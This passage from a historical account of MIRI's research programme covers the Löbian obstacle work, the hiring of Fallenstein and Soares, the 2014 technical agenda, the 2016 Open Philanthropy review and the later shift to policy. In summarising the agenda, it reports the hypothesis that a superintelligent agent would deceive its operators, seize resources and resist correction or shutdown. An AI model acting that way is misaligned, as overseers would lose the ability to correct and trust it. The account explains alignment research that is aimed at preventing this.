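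To show that the series is consistent, Fallenstein first supposed that set theory contains a contradiction. Some number n would then be the first to encode a proof of it. The extra axiom of Tn would add nothing, so Tn would be ordinary arithmetic. Tn−1 would be arithmetic plus the statement that arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T0. Set theory can prove that every theory in such a finite chain is consistent. It can therefore prove that if T0 is inconsistent, set theory is consistent.

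Suppose T0 were inconsistent. Set theory could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. So T0 is consistent if set theory is, and so are the later theories, since an inconsistency in any of them would make the one before it inconsistent too.

Consistency is enough for goals of the form "this never happens". Suppose Tn+1 proved that the AI never destroys the world, but the AI later did. If the world is computable, Tn+1 could also prove that the AI destroyed it, by calculating what happened at that time, and would therefore be inconsistent. So an agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust a proof that the successor will never destroy the world. It cannot in general trust a proof that somebody will eventually press a button, because finding the button unpressed at any one time doesn't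 refute the claim. This restriction also stops the agent from putting off pressing the button forever.

Each theory in the series still proves slightly more than the next. But from some point on, they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. An agent that starts from that point can have arbitrarily many generations of successors of similar strength, if its goal has the right form.

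### From associate to staff

In January 2014 MIRI invited Soares to become a research associate. He lived in Seattle and planned to keep his job at Google and do the research in his free time. When readers on Less Wrong asked why he didn't leave Google, he said that his salary paid for the research and that he donated a fair part of it to MIRI. He had not been doing research long enough to be confident that it was worth more than his donations. He also needed money to live on, and MIRI could support few full-time researchers. If it took on more, he wrote, "I should certainly not be at the top of the list."

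Less than three months later, on 1 April 2014, Soares started as a full-time employee. Muehlhauser commented that he expected future hires to serve as research associates first. Associateships gave an organisation with little money a cheap way to see how someone worked outside the excitement of a workshop. They also suited people like Soares, who had a well-paid job and the energy to do mathematics after work, better than people who could not afford to work unpaid.

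In the review of 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that he expected to make two hires and that one of them was waiting for a visa. He did not say which. The public announcement on 13 March gave no start date for either, and Fallenstein's does not seem to be on record.

In this announcement, MIRI based its case for Fallenstein on her results. She had attended four workshops and contributed to "Löbian cooperation", the kind of reasoning that leads two FairBots to cooperate, as well as to parametric polymorphism and the monster. MIRI said that Soares had worked through much of the courses list in time for the December workshop and had shown there that he could contribute in several ways, including writing. The two were already collaborating on several papers.

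MIRI announced two part-time appointments in the same post. Robby Bensinger would continue describing open problems with Yudkowsky, and Katja Grace, who had written a report for MIRI on progress in algorithms, would work on forecasting. Muehlhauser counted all four as new researchers in his March newsletter. MIRI had scheduled its next workshop for May, and in the announcement it advised anyone who wanted to join the team to apply to a future workshop.

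MIRI had watched Fallenstein work for most of a year on a problem to which she had brought her own approach. It had seen Soares at one workshop, and much of the case for hiring him was how quickly he had learned. Neither was the kind of experienced researcher that Muehlhauser said the workshops lacked. But both had taken up the problems because they were worried about AI, and Muehlhauser thought this motivation distinguished the most useful participants.

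Both had also done a lot of work before MIRI invited them. Fallenstein had published an approach to the Löbian obstacle, and Soares had spent nearly 500 hours studying textbooks. Someone who only followed the announcement's advice to apply to a workshop would have started well behind either of them.

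## From workshop participants to research staff, 2014 and after

Fallenstein and Soares both joined the staff in April 2014, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). The next workshop ran from 3 to 11 May, and MIRI described all nine participants as veterans of earlier ones. They were Fallenstein, Soares, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Bárász, Herreshoff, LaVictoire, Qiaochu Yuan and Nisan Stiennon of Stanford. It was MIRI's only research workshop that year. MIRI wanted to put more effort into recruiting and to give its researchers time to write up old results.

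### A plan for newcomers

In June, Muehlhauser explained the change in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014). He wrote that the workshops had made progress and led MIRI to hire two researchers, but that people who had not followed the research for long found it hard to contribute. They needed better tutorials and more time to think. MIRI therefore expected new research to come from its staff, workshops of veteran participants, and visitors who came for a few days to work on a problem they already knew.

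For newcomers, Muehlhauser planned tutorials in several cities, a published overview of the research agenda, and more money for MIRIx workshops, which local groups organised themselves. He was also considering cash prizes, for example for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle. And he wanted to publish Yudkowsky's Sequences as a book, partly because the people who had contributed most to the research had read them. (People who had followed MIRI for years were likely to have read them anyway.)

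The plan says that MIRI had made its job offer to researchers "more competitive", but it gives no terms. *MIRI's April 2014 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014) had advertised for a mathematics researcher, offering competitive pay and possibly a visa, but it gave no figures either. In February, MIRI (2014) had told would-be researchers to apply to a workshop rather than directly for a job. The only workshop that year was for veterans, so a newcomer who took this advice would have had to wait until the summer of 2015.

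By March 2015 there were 14 active MIRIx groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. Muehlhauser still thought the research programme had grown less than he had hoped, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting projects. He had once defended employing four operations staff for one researcher, but recruiting more researchers evidently took even more administration.

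### The technical agenda

MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports in 2014, up from 10 in 2013, seven of which were short reports from the December workshop. By his own count, Soares wrote or co-wrote twelve papers in about a year, nine of them as lead author. The most important was the research agenda he wrote with Fallenstein. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it on 23 December. Muehlhauser had heard that AI researchers were starting to take the risks seriously and that they wanted to know what they and their students could work on.

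Soares and Fallenstein (2014) begin *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by observing that more resources help with almost any goal. By default, a superintelligent agent would therefore have reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction. To avoid this, designers have to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, find a way to specify good goals, and make sure the agent helps them fix their mistakes.

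They argue that testing would not be enough, because a powerful search can find solutions that nobody thought to rule out. In one experiment, researchers used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this design.

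Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't determine the next move. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer can build the whole tree, but without the idea of such a tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut works. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, but thought this too dangerous when mistakes could kill people.

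The agenda covers six areas:

- Realistic world models: how can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? And if its goal is to make diamond, defined by an arrangement of atoms, how does it recognise diamond once it has learned quantum physics?
- Decision theory: a deterministic agent will take only one action, so what does it mean to ask what would happen if it took another? Two identical programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot influence each other, yet they are bound to make the same choice.
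- Logical uncertainty: how can an agent reason without logical omniscience? Someone who knows exactly how a complicated machine works may still be unable to tell where a ball dropped into it will come out.
- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge: how can an agent reason about a smarter one, whose actions it can't work out in advance? The Löbian obstacle belongs here.
- Error tolerance: how can one design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason either to prevent the press or to cause it?
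- Value learning: how can a system learn what people want and also be made to pursue it? Understanding is not enough. People know what natural selection "intended" sex for, and they use contraceptives anyway.

Three of these areas drew directly on the workshops. The agenda's decision theory section cites the work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Its logical uncertainty section cites Sawin and Demski's July 2013 result, which rules out any computable approximation to one otherwise attractive way of assigning probabilities to logical statements. Its section on Vingean reflection builds on the tiling agents paper. The question of an agent inside its own world came mostly from the problem descriptions by Yudkowsky and Bensinger. The last two areas drew little on the workshops, though Yudkowsky had posed the shutdown problem at the October 2013 meeting.

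Soares and Fallenstein gave the first four areas the most space because these had the most questions that people could already work on. One reason was surely that MIRI had spent a year of workshops looking for such questions there. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) shows the same imbalance. MIRI had made more progress than it expected on logical uncertainty and on agents inside their own world, and less than it expected on error tolerance. Value learning had been a low priority.

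### Recruiting with four researchers

LaVictoire joined the staff in March 2015, having attended two workshops in 2013 and the one in May 2014, and having been a research associate. Between May and August 2015, MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops: three on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Newcomers had only one topic to learn at each workshop, and four MIRI researchers to talk to, since Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire attended all six, with five to seven guests each time.

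At the first of these workshops, Scott Garrabrant, then at UCLA, proposed a conjecture about using the lengths of proofs to define what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Sam Eisenstat, another guest, later refuted both the conjecture and a revised version of it. MIRI eventually hired both of them. Garrabrant, who had visited MIRI to work on its problems in 2014, before the workshop, became a research fellow in December 2015 after a period as an associate. Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, who had attended two of the 2013 workshops, also joined in 2015.

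MIRI began to pay its associates in 2015, after a successful summer fundraiser, which opened the role to people who could not afford to work unpaid. Workshops remained the normal step before a job, but people often came to them from a MIRIx group or independent study. Many did part-time contract work before MIRI offered them a post. In March 2016, MIRI also advertised directly for a specialist, in *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*.

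The research staff grew from three to six in 2015 even though Soares left it to become executive director. He replaced Muehlhauser, who left for GiveWell. Muehlhauser (2015) announced in *June 2015 Newsletter* that Soares would take over on 1 June with the unanimous support of the board. Soares had been a full-time researcher for fourteen months. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as So8res, that he expected to spend much less time on specific mathematical problems and more on global coordination and on academics.

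Fallenstein stayed in research. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded her project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned. The institute chose 37 projects, including hers, from nearly 300 applicants, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. With Taylor and Christiano, she developed reflective oracles, a mathematical device for studying agents that reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. Jan Leike, who had attended the Oxford workshop in 2013, then worked with Taylor and Fallenstein to apply these oracles to a long-standing problem in game theory.

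Fallenstein also worked with Ramana Kumar of Cambridge, another participant in the Oxford workshop. They used HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, to specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems. Each system trusts the next, provided that they cannot keep passing a task along forever. This condition excludes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent always puts off pressing the button.

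### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, examined MIRI's research in 2016 to decide how much money to give it. Open Philanthropy looked at five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months: Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, a draft by the research associate Vanessa Kosoy, two papers led by Garrabrant, and an unpublished result on logical induction. All except Fallenstein and Kumar's dealt with logical uncertainty.

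Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers reviewed each of the first four papers. The advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Christopher Olah. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, by then one of its programme officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

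Christiano and Steinhardt had taken part in MIRI's workshops, Dewey had been one of its associates, and Steinhardt and Amodei had criticised its strategy in October 2013. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to find out what an additional researcher would contribute, and it wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have helped write. The review is therefore better evidence about the people MIRI hired in 2015 than about the mathematics of the 2013 workshops.

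The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by comparing the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. Its outside reviewer found it technically impressive and thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-modifying program.

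The advisers also doubted the work's relevance. They agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years. One outside reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though this reviewer liked the general area and had only glanced at some of the other papers. Steinhardt had raised a similar worry in October 2013.

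Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with most of one adviser's argument about the Löbian obstacle. The adviser doubted that it would be a problem for practical AI systems, because a system that reasons with probabilities could judge its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. Soares noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves. Steinhardt had made a similar argument in 2013, and Fallenstein had rejected it.

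Soares defended the research on different grounds, arguing that logic was the best tool available for studying how a reasoner should handle claims it cannot yet settle. Real systems would use rules of thumb, he argued, but a rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. He thought the main disagreement, which the papers under review could not settle, was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning.

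Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy saw excerpts from an email from Yudkowsky to Soares about MIRI's methods. Yudkowsky expected the techniques that would eventually matter to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took impressive-looking mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He may have been right, but this leaves outsiders with no obvious way to recognise good work. MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, so when they were unimpressed, that was no evidence either way.

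MIRI admitted that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable, but its better answer was that Garrabrant's two papers had led directly to a stronger result, logical induction. One paper shows how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims, for example, add up to at most 1. The other shows how to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of π comes to expect 3 and 8 equally often. The simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, but logical induction does both.

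Only Dewey and Christiano had reviewed this result, based on a presentation. In an online question-and-answer session in October, Robby Bensinger reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered it important (MIRI 2016). The reviewers had thought the research directions of the two earlier papers were unlikely to be productive, and they were wrong about the mathematics. Logical induction did not resolve their separate doubts about whether such mathematics would make AI safer.

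Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have been enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its reasons for giving anything included its own uncertainty, MIRI's early work describing the AI alignment problem, and the hope that MIRI would draw more technical people into the field. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

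### Two members of the first workshop

Bárász and Herreshoff, who both worked at Google when they attended the November 2012 workshop, received offers from MIRI years later. Bárász received his after MIRI's 2015 summer events. He was not on the lists for the six introductory workshops, so he had presumably attended the three-week summer programme that MIRI sponsored. In July 2016 MIRI wrote that he planned to join, and in October its chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, said that Bárász and Abram Demski had signed on.

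In spring 2017 MIRI announced that Herreshoff and Eisenstat would start in April. They were its first new research fellows since 2015, so neither Bárász nor Demski had started by then. MIRI listed Demski with a MIRI affiliation at a workshop that November, but Bárász does not appear on its later workshop lists and seems never to have taken the job. Herreshoff, whom MIRI called one of its earliest research collaborators, joined the staff almost four and a half years after the first workshop.

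### From mathematics to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme that relied more on engineering. *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018) explained that progress depended more directly on the hours researchers could put in, and MIRI started looking for engineers. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed" and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was not referring to the research that had come out of the 2013 workshops, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale without trying to enlarge the team.

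Bourgon became chief executive in 2023, and Soares is now president. In a strategy update after that change, MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, because it no longer expected anyone to solve the technical problem in time. The release of ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public more willing to listen. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. Soares and Yudkowsky had moved furthest from the 2013 plan. They now believed that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves smarter.

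The two published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025. In a job advertisement from about December that year, MIRI described its efforts as largely split between communications and technical research on governance. Fallenstein appears to have stayed throughout. Siviq's *Benya Fallenstein*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists her as a full-time research fellow at MIRI as late as 2024, but the filings don't show what she was working on.

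MIRI's *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* describes an eight-week fellowship, announced in December 2025 for early 2026, that would pay $1,200 a week. "Research fellow" had once been the title of a permanent post at MIRI. Fellows would spend the first week in Berkeley, with flights and housing paid, choosing a project from MIRI's list or designing their own. They would spend the other seven weeks working on it, mostly remotely. At 40 hours a week, MIRI would see about 320 hours of each fellow's work, whereas in 2013 it usually had only one week with a workshop participant.
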